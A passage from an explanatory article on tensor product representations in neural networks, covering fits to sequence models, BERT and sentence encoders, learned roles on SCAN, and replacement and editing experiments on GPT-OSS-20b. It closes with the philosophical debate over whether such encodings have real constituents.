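| Copying | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 0% |
| Reversing | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Interleaving | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 0% |
| Sorting | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% |

Left-to-right and right-to-left roles have the same number of adjustable vectors, and either scheme can identify any list. Their very different scores on copying and reversing must therefore come from how well each scheme matches the network. Interleaving takes items from both ends of the list, and only bidirectional roles fit it well.

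A likely reason for the low scores of wickelroles is that "M between Q and Z" has the same vector wherever it occurs in the list, while the network's encoding depends on position. Smolensky also pointed out that some different strings get the same bindings. That is a less likely reason for the low scores, because such strings need several repeated letters and are rare among random lists.

### Sorting as a control

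Sorting a list makes its original order irrelevant, so a network that sorts could discard the order. The last row of the table suggests that the recurrent networks mostly did, because the bag of words fits almost as well as any other scheme. Since the bag of words can succeed under this method, its failure on the other three tasks reflects something about those networks.

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues repeated the control with letters and all four kinds of network. The bag of words again fitted reasonably well, but bidirectional roles fitted better for most of the networks, so those networks had kept some information about order. They also tried alphabetical roles, which number each letter by its alphabetical rank within the sequence, so the letters of Q M Z C are third, second, fourth and first. Alphabetical roles fitted best for the perceptron, at 97.9%, and for the standard transformer,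 at only 87.1%. Wickelroles fitted best for the recurrent network, at 93.5%, and for the bottleneck transformer, at 97.9%.

The perceptrons sorted 97.3% of lists correctly, slightly fewer than the formula fitted to them did. The lower scores for some other networks could mean that they build only a rough TPR when a task doesn't depend on order. They might also combine several kinds of role, which no single scheme in the test would match.

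### Sentence encoders and BERT

The networks used to encode real sentences before 2019 resembled the sorting networks. McCoy and colleagues tested four of them in the 2018 study. InferSent and SPINN were trained on SNLI, the inference task also used with HUBERT. Skip-thought was trained to predict neighbouring sentences, and the Stanford sentiment model to rate film reviews.

These encoders have no decoder that reproduces the sentence, so the test needed a substitute. McCoy and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's real encodings, froze it, and gave it the fitted vectors instead. They then counted how often its answer stayed the same. On tasks about sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, they found no marked difference between the bag of words and the structured schemes. SNLI gave a more varied picture:

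| Encoder | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Tree position | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 77% | 74% | 77% | 77% | 71% |
| SPINN | 72% | 72% | 73% | 76% | 58% |
| Stanford sentiment model | 48% | 51% | 49% | 67% | 49% |
| Skip-thought | 37% | 37% | 36% | 36% | 37% |

SNLI has three possible answers, so the fits to Skip-thought are barely better than guessing. For InferSent, word positions add only a few points to the bag of words. Tree positions, which give each word its place in a parse tree, add 18 points for both SPINN and the sentiment model. Both networks combine words by following a parse tree, so it makes sense that this scheme fits them best.

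McCoy and colleagues also used sentence analogies to look for structure. If an encoding uses left-to-right roles, then "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because both differences leave only "now" in third place. They wrote analogies that hold under some role schemes and fail under others. For all four encoders, analogies that hold only under a bag-of-words scheme were less accurate than those that respect word positions. The encodings therefore contained some information about order, though it had little effect on most of the classifiers.

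They suggest this happened because the training tasks required little attention to word order. A 2016 model had already achieved high accuracy on SNLI while ignoring word order completely. If they are right, the sentence encoders discarded most of the word order for the same reason as the sorting networks.

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, applied the method to BERT's vector for the special marker at the start of the input, which BERT uses to classify whole sentences. They found that tree positions gave the best fit of five role schemes and concluded that BERT combines words in a way that resembles classical trees. But Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) point out in *A Primer in BERTology* that the schemes differed very little in squared error. Such small differences don't show whether the tree scheme captures anything that affects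 BERT's output, so this is weak evidence for trees.

### Learning the roles

Hand-written schemes can also fail on networks that do depend on order. One recurrent network in the 2018 study had a decoder that processed the output in both directions and combined the results. It copied 95% of lists correctly, but no scheme achieved a substitution accuracy above 40%. For a network with the same encoder but a one-directional decoder, bidirectional roles reached 99%. The 2026 tests did not include two-directional decoders, so their consistently high scores may not extend to every network that can copy or reverse a list.

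A low score may mean that the network does not use a TPR or that the analyst tried the wrong roles. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) reduces the second risk by learning the roles instead of having the analyst specify them. It adds to the formula an LSTM that assigns weights to 50 role vectors for each input word, much as HUBERT's role branch does, and a penalty pushes the LSTM towards choosing a single role. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and the network under study remains frozen.

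The test used a recurrent network trained on SCAN, in which the command "jump opposite left", for example, means turning left twice and then jumping. The network got 98.5% of the test commands right. The table shows the substitution accuracy for each way of assigning roles.

| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, weighted mixtures | 94.8% |
| Learned, one role per word, formula refitted | 92.4% |
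| Learned, one role per word, formula not refitted | 81.7% |
| Wickelroles | 44.0% |
| Bidirectional | 10.7% |
| Right-to-left | 7.0% |
| Left-to-right | 6.7% |
| Bag of words | 4.5% |
| Tree position | 4.3% |

The learned roles reveal structure in this network that an analyst might have missed with only the hand-written schemes, but they also make the formula more flexible. The LSTM reads the other words in the command and could pass information about them into a weighted mixture of roles. Limiting each word to one of 50 roles leaves much less room for this, and accuracy after refitting was still 92.4%. That figure is therefore the better evidence that the network adds up bindings.

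Many of the learned roles were interpretable. Role 30 occurred only with the word "and", and role 17 occurred only in commands that contained "after". Role 8 marked the last word before "after", and role 46 marked the last word of the whole command. "Twice" or "thrice" appears in those positions, if the command has one. A decoder could use these roles to tell which part of the command to carry out first and how many times to repeat each action.

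Soulos and colleagues used such patterns, drawn only from the training commands, to write explicit rules for assigning roles. The rules matched the LSTM's role assignments for every word in 98.7% of the test commands. The roles mostly depend on a word's position within its part of the command, which explains why counting from the ends of the whole command worked badly. Editing individual bindings also changed the network's output as the rules predicted.

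Soulos and colleagues then returned to the four sentence encoders. Compared with the bag of words, learned roles reduced the squared error by about 40% for the sentiment model, 21% for SPINN and 7% for InferSent, but increased it by 5% for Skip-thought. They concluded that these results were still not evidence of compositional structure in the encoders. The reductions for SPINN and the sentiment model are fairly large, but squared error doesn't measure whether the extra detail matters for any task.

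### What a good fit leaves open

A successful formula contains the information the decoder needs, but it may also make distinctions that the network doesn't. For example, a bidirectional formula can reproduce left-to-right roles exactly by giving the same vector to every role with the same number of letters to its left. The near-perfect bidirectional fits therefore don't show that each network tracks positions from both ends. For reversing, right-to-left roles do almost as well with six role vectors instead of 21, so they are probably closer to what the network uses.

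In 2026, McCoy and colleagues only wanted to know whether some TPR would fit, so they didn't look for the simplest adequate description. An analyst could find one by removing distinctions from the formula until its accuracy fell. Soulos and colleagues had let the method learn its roles, but McCoy and colleagues chose tasks where people could make a sensible guess about the roles, so that they could concentrate on how a network encodes them. For an unfamiliar task, the analyst may have no good guess.

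Encodings without separate fillers and roles can also produce a good fit. McCoy and colleagues showed this with an encoder that gave every letter-position pair its own random vector and added the vectors together. DISCOVER fitted it well, even though pairs that shared a letter or position had unrelated vectors. Filler and role vectors with 20 entries are almost long enough to give every pairing of 26 letters and 21 roles an independent vector. The fits on lists therefore show only that each letter adds its own contribution to the encoding, and that this contribution depends on the letter's position and the list's length but hardly at all on the other letters. Showing that letters and positions are separate parts would require the formula to work for pairs left out of the fitting as well.

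The fit doesn't identify the binding operation either, or show how the network builds the encoding. A recurrent network that reads from left to right has no information about how many letters will follow the current one, so it can't assign the final bidirectional role immediately. It must somehow adjust the contributions of earlier letters as new ones arrive. Soulos and colleagues raise the same question about SCAN, where a network that has read "jump right" may have to revise its encoding when the next word is "twice". They suggest fitting the encodings of partial commands to find out how this happens.

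### Fitting the whole encoding or reading one property

Most research on structure in language models predicts some property of a sentence from its encoding, the reverse of DISCOVER, which predicts the encoding from the words and their roles. In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) trained classifiers on BERT's encodings to identify elements of a sentence defined by its structure. They found that the lower layers encode word positions well, while the higher layers use a more hierarchical encoding. Rogers and colleagues also describe work by Hewitt and Manning, who recovered grammatical trees from a linear transformation of BERT's token vectors.

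Results like these are compatible with the tiny advantage of tree positions in Jawahar and colleagues' experiment. One reason is that Hewitt and Manning used the vectors of individual words. Another is that a classifier can succeed if the tree affects only a small part of a vector, while DISCOVER is designed to account for all of it. The networks that sort show this second difference. Bidirectional roles improve the fit for most of them, so a probe might well detect the order of the input, but the bag of words already accounts for most of their correct answers.

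When an analyst fits a tensor-product representation to a whole encoding, anything in the encoding other than words and their positions counts as error. The vector for a real sentence may also reflect its topic, its tone or the likely next word. Lists of random letters avoid this problem, and so does SCAN, where a fixed set of rules determines every output. Large language models add a practical difficulty because they produce many vectors, and the analyst has to decide which of them should contain the sentence before fitting anything.

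## Replacing and editing the encodings of large language models

In seven large language models, McCoy and colleagues (2026) first fitted the vector for the period at the end of a sentence. They then fitted the vectors for a single model's whole input at every layer, and edited parts of those vectors to see whether the model's answers changed.

### The vector for the final period

The period is a natural choice because it comes after the whole sentence. Earlier studies had also found that the vectors of punctuation marks carry information about whole sentences, such as whether a statement is true.

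The models, released between 2019 and 2025, are GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b. All have public weights, which the method requires because it works on internal vectors. McCoy and colleagues analysed five layers of each model, from the first to the last, on three kinds of text.

| Text | Example | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness | 300 nouns |
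| Simple sentences | The spy helped the poet | 80 nouns, 16 verbs |
| Complex sentences | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer | 80 nouns, 20 verbs, 10 adjectives |

A language model has no component that turns the period's vector back into text, so McCoy and colleagues trained decoders, small transformers that receive only this vector and have to output the text before the period. They trained a separate decoder for each model, layer and kind of text, and counted an output as correct only if every word was right. The decoders recovered all the simple sentences, typically more than 85% of the lists, and typically more than half of the complex sentences. The period's vector therefore contains a good deal of information about which words came before it and in what order.

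The researchers next fitted a linearly transformed TPR to the period's vectors and gave the decoder the fitted vectors for new texts. Before fitting, they rescaled the vectors so that every entry had the same average and spread. Language model vectors often have a few entries with huge values that matter little for the output, and without rescaling, these would account for most of the squared error.

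For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. A scheme that defines each word's role by the word before it did much worse, even though it has 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme has only 12. The lists never repeated a word, so each word's predecessor would have been enough to reconstruct the order.

For simple sentences, the roles of subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy. But in these sentences the subject is always the second word and the object the last, so the result doesn't show whether the roles are grammatical or just word positions.

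Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on GPT-OSS-20b, OLMo-2-13B and a smaller Qwen3 model, with sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Their TPRs accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the period's vectors in all three models. They accounted for more than 90% of the variance in three embedding models, which are trained to produce one vector for a whole text. Because only the subject, verb and object differ between sentences, any variance that the TPR misses must come from particular combinations of words or from an imperfect fit. A decoder can still succeed without the missing variance if the rest is enough to tell the words apart.

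### Word order and grammar

Complex sentences vary in structure, so they can be used to distinguish grammatical roles from positions in a sequence. McCoy and colleagues compared bidirectional roles with syntactic roles, which describe how a word connects to the main verb. In the example about the runner and the magician, "runner" is the subject of the main verb, and "polite" is an adjective of that subject. Bidirectional roles consistently fitted well, and substantially better than syntactic roles.

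The test may have favoured word order, since the decoder had to reproduce the words in sequence. To check, the researchers trained new decoders to output a parse of the sentence, either as nested phrases or as a list of which word depends on which. They used the same fitted vectors, and bidirectional roles still did best.

The period's vector probably records mainly a sequence of words, and the decoder learns to work out the grammar from it. This is fairly easy for sentences generated from a short list of rules. The models don't necessarily ignore grammar, since the vectors of other tokens may contain more grammatical information. But this explanation gives little support to Jawahar and colleagues' proposal, made for BERT, that a network summarizes a sentence as a tree.

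### Why fitted vectors were easier to decode

With bidirectional roles, decoders often reproduced complex sentences much more accurately from the fitted vectors than from the real ones. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reproduced 71% of the sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the fitted ones, even though it was trained only on real vectors. For a twelve-word sentence, these scores correspond to about 97% and 99.7% accuracy per word, if the errors are independent.

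Suppose that "clever" as the third of twelve words makes a slightly different contribution to the vector in each sentence, depending on the words around it. The formula has only one vector for "clever" in that role, and minimizing the squared error pulls it towards the average of all the variants. The decoder also has to learn what "clever" in third place usually looks like, because the variation is different in every sentence. If it then receives the average itself, that variation can no longer cause errors, so the decoder would probably make fewer mistakes than it does with the original encodings.

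McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have the structure of a TPR, but only approximately. The decoder's high score on the fitted vectors suggests that it relies on that structure. However, the formula receives the words of the sentence as input, so it includes every word at full strength, even if the real vector has nearly lost one. The 96% therefore does not measure how much GPT-OSS has stored in the period's vector.

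The period experiments also don't show whether the language models themselves use these vectors in this form, because the researchers trained new networks as the decoders.

### Replacing the whole input of GPT-OSS

For a more direct test, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, do the decoding itself on six tasks.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
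| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Code execution | Apply a function that adds "Q" at the front to the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Active to passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Past to present | The economists stopped the tourists. | The economists stop the tourists. |
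| Statement to question | The painter would visit the doctor. | Would the painter visit the doctor? |

The code problems define two functions and two lists before calling one function on one list, so the model must track which name belongs to which definition. Many of the sentences are longer than these examples, with adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses. GPT-OSS's accuracy was 76% on the syllogisms, 94% on the passives and more than 96% on each of the other tasks.

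The replacement worked as follows:

1. Run GPT-OSS on a large set of problems and collect the vectors for every input token at all 25 layers, counting the initial word vectors as a layer.
2. Fit one TPR formula per layer. The same formula covers all the tokens in that layer.
3. For each new problem, replace all of these vectors with the ones the formulas produce.
4. Let GPT-OSS generate its answer from the replaced vectors, and check whether the answer is correct.

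The instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt kept their original vectors, which are the same for every problem. The formatting tokens after the problem got new vectors, because the originals could contain information about the problem. GPT-OSS therefore produced the answer without access to its own encoding of the problem.

### Five role schemes

A token's vector might describe only that token or also the tokens before it. The roles might be general positions or specific to the task. The researchers compared five schemes to find out. The table shows how each describes the vector for "helped" in "The spy helped the poet".

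| Scheme | Bindings in the vector for "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | "The", "spy" and "helped", all in the same role |
| Position, this token only | "helped" in position (2, 0) |
| Position, all tokens so far | "The" in (0, 2), "spy" in (1, 1), "helped" in (2, 0) |
| Task role, this token only | "helped" as verb |
| Task role, all tokens so far | "The" as subject article at the verb, "spy" as subject noun at the verb, "helped" as verb at the verb |

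The positions are bidirectional but count only the words read so far, so (1, 1) means that "spy" has one word before it and one after it when the model reaches "helped".

Each role in the last scheme combines a word's position with the position of the token whose vector contains that word. In "The tall poet helped the spy", the role of "spy" in the vector for "poet" combines the object noun position of "spy" with the subject noun position of "poet". McCoy and colleagues chose such roles because a word may affect different tokens differently. For example, "tall" describes the poet, so it should matter more for the vector of "poet" than for the vector of "spy".

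The scheme that uses task roles for all tokens up to the current one gave the best results on all six tasks. With the replaced vectors, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed very close to normal, and the largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. This scheme did better than the two that allow only one binding per vector, which suggests that GPT-OSS's vectors combine information about several tokens.

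On the three sentence tasks, general positions did nearly as well as task roles. The scheme with task roles also had more roles than any other on five of the six tasks, and more roles mean more numbers to adjust. On code execution, for example, it had 3,771 roles, against 1,329 for general positions. But the number of roles can't fully explain the advantage of task roles. On syllogisms, task roles did better with 1,772 roles against 1,956. On code execution, the scheme with only each token's own task role did slightly better than general positions for all tokens, with 99 roles instead of 1,329.

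### What the hand-written roles contribute

The researchers wrote separate rules for assigning task roles in each kind of task. In arithmetic, a digit's role includes its place in the expression, whether it is negative, and which operators come before it. In code, a letter's role might be the second element of the list y, where y is the first list in the program. In sentences, the rules identify subjects, objects and the words that modify them.

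Much of the interpretation of the input happens in these rules. The replacement shows that GPT-OSS can produce its answers from vectors that encode this information as a TPR. It doesn't show how GPT-OSS derives the roles, or that its own vectors make all the same distinctions. McCoy and colleagues also assumed the same bindings at every layer, though different layers probably contain different parts of that information.

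For a problem like 2 + 3 × 4, GPT-OSS still has to do the multiplication when it generates the answer. The formula only adds up separate contributions from the tokens, and no sum of one term for 3 and one for 4 can equal their product for all possible digits. GPT-OSS may normally do some of the calculation while it reads the problem, which would explain a small loss on arithmetic, but the experiment doesn't test this.

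### Editing a single binding

Replacing whole vectors doesn't show whether a network responds to the individual bindings in them. Constituent surgery, which Soulos and colleagues introduced in their work on SCAN, tests this by changing one binding and leaving the rest of the real vector alone. If E is a network's encoding of the list Q M Z, an experimenter can change the last letter to U with

E′ = E − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third)

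where the fitted formula supplies W and the vectors for Z, U and third. The constant b plays no part, because it is the same for both lists. If the network uses bindings of this form, it should treat E′ as the encoding of Q M U.

Surgery is in one way a harder test than replacement, because the network has to process a calculated change together with the rest of the real vector, including whatever the formula misses. The fitting procedure minimizes only the squared error, so it does not favour filler and role vectors that produce successful edits.

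McCoy and colleagues first edited the encodings of the small networks that copy, reverse or interleave letters, and nearly all the edits worked. They then edited the period's vector in the seven language models to replace one word in a five-word list or one noun in a two-clause sentence. The decoder's accuracy was similar on edited and unedited vectors.

Each change to a GPT-OSS encoding requires many edits, because the vectors of later tokens also contain information about earlier ones. To turn "spy" into "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", the researchers edited the vectors of "spy" and every token after it. At "helped", they subtracted "spy" in the role "subject noun at the verb" and added "astronaut" in the same role. At "poet", they made the same swap in the role "subject noun at the object noun". The five tokens from "spy" to the period each have a vector in each of the 25 layers,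 so changing this one word requires at least 125 edits.

Across the six tasks, the researchers tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each. On average, GPT-OSS gave the intended output in 90.3% of cases. The table shows ten of the results.

| Edit | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Change a number | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Change a letter in a list | Code | 99% |
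| Change how often a list repeats | Code | 100% |
| Change which function the program calls | Code | 95% |
| Change which list the function receives | Code | 96% |
| Move a letter from one list to the other | Code | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective | Past to present | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | Past to present | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | Past to present | 95.8% |

These ten figures average about 96%, so some of the other edit types must have been well below 90%. The difficulty of the tasks may explain part of the shortfall. GPT-OSS gets only 76% of syllogisms right without editing, and even a perfect edit can't prevent ordinary reasoning errors.

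### Changing a number and moving an adjective

The simplest edits change a filler. The correct answer to −2 + 3 × −4 is −14. The researchers subtracted the bindings that contain 3 and added bindings with 8 in the same roles. GPT-OSS should then answer −34, as if the problem were −2 + 8 × −4. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. To get −34, the network has to multiply 8 by −4, so it must use the new number in its calculation.

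Other edits change the role of a word or clause. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as an object adjective and added it as a subject adjective. GPT-OSS then had to put the sentence into the present tense, so the correct output was "The polite economists stop the tourists." When a relative clause is moved, a verb in it may also have to change from singular to plural to match its new noun. GPT-OSS usually made this change too.

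Some transformers add a fixed vector for each position to the word vectors at the start, and an edit might succeed just by changing that vector. GPT-OSS has no such vectors, and its attention mechanism uses position only when comparing tokens. The network must therefore have learned to encode any position information that an edit changes in a token's vector.

McCoy and colleagues also edited only the vectors of the word they wanted to change, leaving later tokens alone. This worked almost as well as the full edit for changing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS apparently gets a word's identity mainly from the word's own token, while information about its role is spread over many tokens. The traces of "spy" in the vectors of later words therefore seem to matter little when the edit changes content, but much more when it changes the structure of the sentence.

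### Sentence structure or position

Since general positions did nearly as well as grammatical roles on the sentence tasks, the edits might only be moving words from one numbered position to another. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in structure:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
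- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both cases, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase that modifies the subject to the object, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase that modifies the object.

The researchers applied each edit to its own sentence and to the other sentence in the pair. If only numbered positions mattered, either edit should work on either sentence. For each condition, the table gives the accuracy for sentences with a modified subject, then for sentences with a modified object.

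| Task | Modifier | Direction of move | Matching edit | Edit from the other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Later | 100%, 94% | 0%, 0% |
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 100%, 94% | 3%, 0% |
| Passive | Relative clause | Later | 100%, 99% | 0%, 3% |
| Passive | Relative clause | Earlier | 100%, 100% | 53%, 7% |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Later | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
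| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 100%, 100% | 3%, 7% |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Later | 98%, 100% | 4%, 38% |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Earlier | 98%, 100% | 39%, 61% |

With prepositional phrases, the other sentence's edit almost never worked, so numbered position can't explain those results. The results for relative clauses are less clear, because an edit that depended entirely on structure should always fail on the other sentence, but some succeeded in 38% to 61% of cases. GPT-OSS may encode some grammatical roles in relative clauses similarly, or it may combine structure with word order.

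The control also doesn't rule out every simple cue. The two sentences about the dancer differ in whether a verb or a preposition comes before "the tutor", and GPT-OSS could use nearby words like these to distinguish the two uses of "popular" without fully parsing the sentence. Still, the edits clearly change more than a word's position in a sequence.

### How far the results extend

The surgery results are the strongest evidence so far that a large language model uses encodings of this kind, though they cover a narrow range of inputs. The edits change specific parts of an answer, work on several kinds of problem, and follow from a formula that the researchers fitted without regard to editing.

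All the texts came from templates or small grammars with limited vocabularies. The tests on GPT-OSS used only words that the model treats as a single token, and the sentence tasks never repeated a noun, verb or adjective within a sentence. A short conventional program could perform all six tasks perfectly. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on open-ended text, such as a news article or a conversation, where the fillers and roles are much less obvious. McCoy and colleagues say that extending it to such text will probably require a method that finds the roles automatically.

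Only GPT-OSS had its whole input replaced. The tests on it covered six tasks and five role schemes, with five runs of each combination, and took a little over 3,000 hours of processing time on high-end GPUs, or about 20 hours per run. That is practical for a single task, but covering a model's full range of abilities would be harder, because each task had its own formulas and the roles came from hand-written rules.

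No independent group seems to have repeated the GPT-OSS experiments since the paper appeared in August 2026, when only part of its code was public. Zhang and McCoy confirm that TPRs fit the period's vector fairly well in three models, but McCoy co-wrote both papers, and this result isn't evidence about the edits to GPT-OSS.

A later paper, *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), sets out a different way to test binding by editing. The method adds a scaled vector to one token's encoding to push an entity towards being the doer or the receiver of an action, then measures the change in the model's relative preference between two sentences with opposite roles. A separate check tests whether the edits are strong enough to affect behaviour at all. If they aren't, a null result counts as uninterpretable, not as evidence against binding. The same caution applies to the edits that failed in GPT-OSS, because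 a failure could mean that the network doesn't use the binding or only that the fitted vector for it was inaccurate.

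## Whether content and role are independent parts

The edits to GPT-OSS are evidence that the network uses bindings, but they don't show that a binding consists of a word and a role as separate parts. Each edit changed one binding, so the edits could have worked equally well if "polite" as a subject adjective and "polite" as an object adjective had unrelated vectors.

A word's content and role can be "separate" in three senses. Given the encoding and a role, one may be able to recover the word that fills that role. The word may contribute the same vector in every role. Or the network may be able to handle a word in a role where that word has never appeared before.

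Recovery is the easiest standard to meet. A TPR with linearly independent roles allows exact recovery, and trained decoders recovered every simple sentence from the vector for its final period in seven language models. But an encoding that gives each word-role pair its own random vector can also allow recovery, so recovery is weak evidence that words and roles are separate parts. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* adopts a stricter standard. To understand both "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo", a system must use the same representations of the words and roles in both sentences, and the same function for combining them.

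### Whether the parts are present at all

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. They explained this with a language of thought, in which thoughts have reusable parts and mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged. Researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks then faced a dilemma. A network without structured representations could not explain systematicity, and a network with them would merely implement a classical symbol system.

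Smolensky offered the TPR as a way out, since it has structure but doesn't look like a classical string of symbols. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that it has the wrong kind of structure. Their argument depends on defining a classical constituent as something that must occur whenever the whole expression occurs, as "Jack" must be written whenever "Jack loves Jill" is written. Aydede quotes and examines this definition in *Language of Thought*.

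A tensor product doesn't generally meet this condition, as *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* illustrates with two short vectors. Joining (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.6) end to end gives six numbers that include both originals. Their outer product has nine numbers, beginning with 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and contains neither original.

Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a part must be present in an encoding to cause anything. If the vector for Jack isn't there, no mental process can respond to it, so it can't explain why a person who has one thought about Jack can have the others. On this view, a TPR may represent a structure without having one, just as a written description of a house doesn't have rooms.

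The weak step in Fodor and McLaughlin's argument is the claim that only parts that are literally present can guide processing. Aydede notes that they treat this as obvious and never really argue for it. Hadley, who rejects their argument, says that if it were correct, it would probably count against every existing connectionist system, not just Smolensky's.

Smolensky replied in a 67-page paper, and McLaughlin (1997) had room to answer only part of it in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. The mathematics of TPRs bears directly on the dispute about causes. Smolensky shows that a network can compute a class of symbolic functions in one parallel step, using a linear map from the encoding of the input structure to that of the output structure, without having to extract the symbols and process them one at a time.

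The role-swapping matrix from the running example does this on a small scale by turning the encoding of "cats chase dogs" into the encoding of "dogs chase cats" in a single multiplication. The vector for cats, (1, 2), is not a row or column of either encoding matrix, yet the same multiplication works for any two nouns. Explaining why it works for all of them requires mentioning the fillers and roles.

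Whether the parts are literally present also depends on the choice of coordinates. If each role has its own column of the matrix, the encoding contains the vectors for cats and dogs. An invertible linear map converts this version into the one with overlapping roles. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* makes a similar point, that rotating a vector space hides the parts but leaves an equivalent structure. A network whose next step is a learned linear map can do the same things with either version, so it would be strange if only one of them could explain systematic thought.

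In GPT-OSS, subtracting one binding and adding another usually changed the answer as predicted. This is some evidence that bindings causally affect the answer, in the sense experimenters normally use. But each edit swapped a whole word-role pair, so the result doesn't support the same claim about words or roles individually.

*Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) quotes at length another of Fodor and McLaughlin's arguments, which has held up better. They argue that a classical system that can represent "a loves b" must also be able to represent "b loves a", but a neural network need not. An engineer can wire a network to have this connection, but could just as easily make its ability to represent "a loves b" depend on its ability to represent something unrelated.

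Guarini answers that the term "connectionist architecture" is too vague. Neural networks in general don't guarantee that parts can be recombined, but a network that works by tensor products does. If it has vectors for Jack, Jill, loving and the three roles, the same operations let it represent Jack loving Jill, Jill loving Jack, and either of them loving themselves. Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector can be split into parts in many ways. Guarini replies that a classical system also needs a mechanism that splits "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill".

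This defence works for networks designed around tensor products, such as the Differentiable Tree Machine. It doesn't cover GPT-OSS, whose design doesn't require such an encoding. If GPT-OSS's encodings have tensor-product form, that form came from training, which may have produced it for only some words and roles.

### Whether a word stays the same in every role

Psychologists who accept that the mind uses symbols object to multiplication for a different reason. Holyoak and Hummel (2000), in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, start with networks that use one set of units for John as lover and a separate set for John as beloved, and so do not encode that both are John.

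They show why this matters with a rule about jealousy: if one person loves a second, and the second loves a third, then the first is jealous of the third. Given "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves George", people can infer that John is jealous of George. To do so, they have to recognize that Mary is the beloved in the first sentence and the lover in the second. A general resemblance between the sentences and the rule might suggest that somebody is jealous, but not who.

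Hummel and Holyoak (1997), in *Distributed Representations of Structure*, had already built an alternative called LISA, a model of reasoning by analogy. LISA binds John to his current role dynamically, by making the units for both fire in sync. The units for John are the same in every role, and only the timing of their firing changes.

Hummel, Holyoak and Doumas object that tensor products do not keep content and role independent. Martin and Doumas (2020), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, tested this with simulations and two experiments on people. A cactus and a penguin have little in common, but in "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin" both belong to the set of fuzzy things. People judged two things similar when they shared a role, even if they had judged them dissimilar in isolation. Tensor products did not reproduce this pattern.

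The critics are right about networks that compare only bound vectors. The similarity of two bound pairs is the similarity of their words multiplied by the similarity of their roles. If the roles are orthogonal, Mary-as-beloved is therefore no closer to Mary-as-lover than to George-as-lover, and such a network could not apply the jealousy rule.

When two words have the same role, the cosine between their tensor products equals the cosine between the word vectors alone. If cactus and penguin have a cosine of 0.1, so do fuzzy cactus and fuzzy penguin. Sharing a role therefore can't make two things more alike, whatever role vectors the designer chooses. So Martin and Doumas's result doesn't depend on orthogonal roles, and it counts against any theory that people judge similarity by directly comparing plain tensor products.

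Unbinding answers much of the objection about identity. In the running example, cats-as-subject and cats-as-object both give (1, 2) when each is unbound with the vector for its own role. A network that unbinds before it compares can therefore detect that the beloved in one sentence is the lover in the other, even if the roles are orthogonal. The independence the critics have in mind is available after one linear step, though it may be absent from the bound vectors.

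A linearly transformed TPR can also reproduce the judgments about fuzzy things without unbinding. If all the filler vectors share a component, binding them to a role creates a part of the encoding that depends only on the role, and the linear transformation W can magnify that part. Two fuzzy things would then have similar encodings even if they had little else in common.

There is a little evidence on whether the brain uses orthogonal roles. A brain-imaging study by Frankland and Greene found one region that carried information about who performs an action and an adjacent one that carried information about who undergoes it. If each role has its own set of brain cells, the patterns for the two roles are orthogonal. Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, reanalysed that study's data, which came from 25 people reading sentences made from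 four nouns and five verbs. They modelled both roles at once and concluded that the patterns overlap.

The effects were only around 1 to 2%, and Lalisse and Smolensky describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also treated the pattern for each noun in each role as a single unit, so the analysis doesn't show whether the patterns for "cat" in the two roles have anything in common.

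One way to test whether content and role are independent in a language model is to check whether a single vector per word is enough for all the word's roles. If it is, a formula fitted to data with the word in some roles should predict the word's contribution in a role the word did not have in the data. Comparing the fitted filler and role vectors cannot settle the question, because different sets of vectors fit equally well.

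### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

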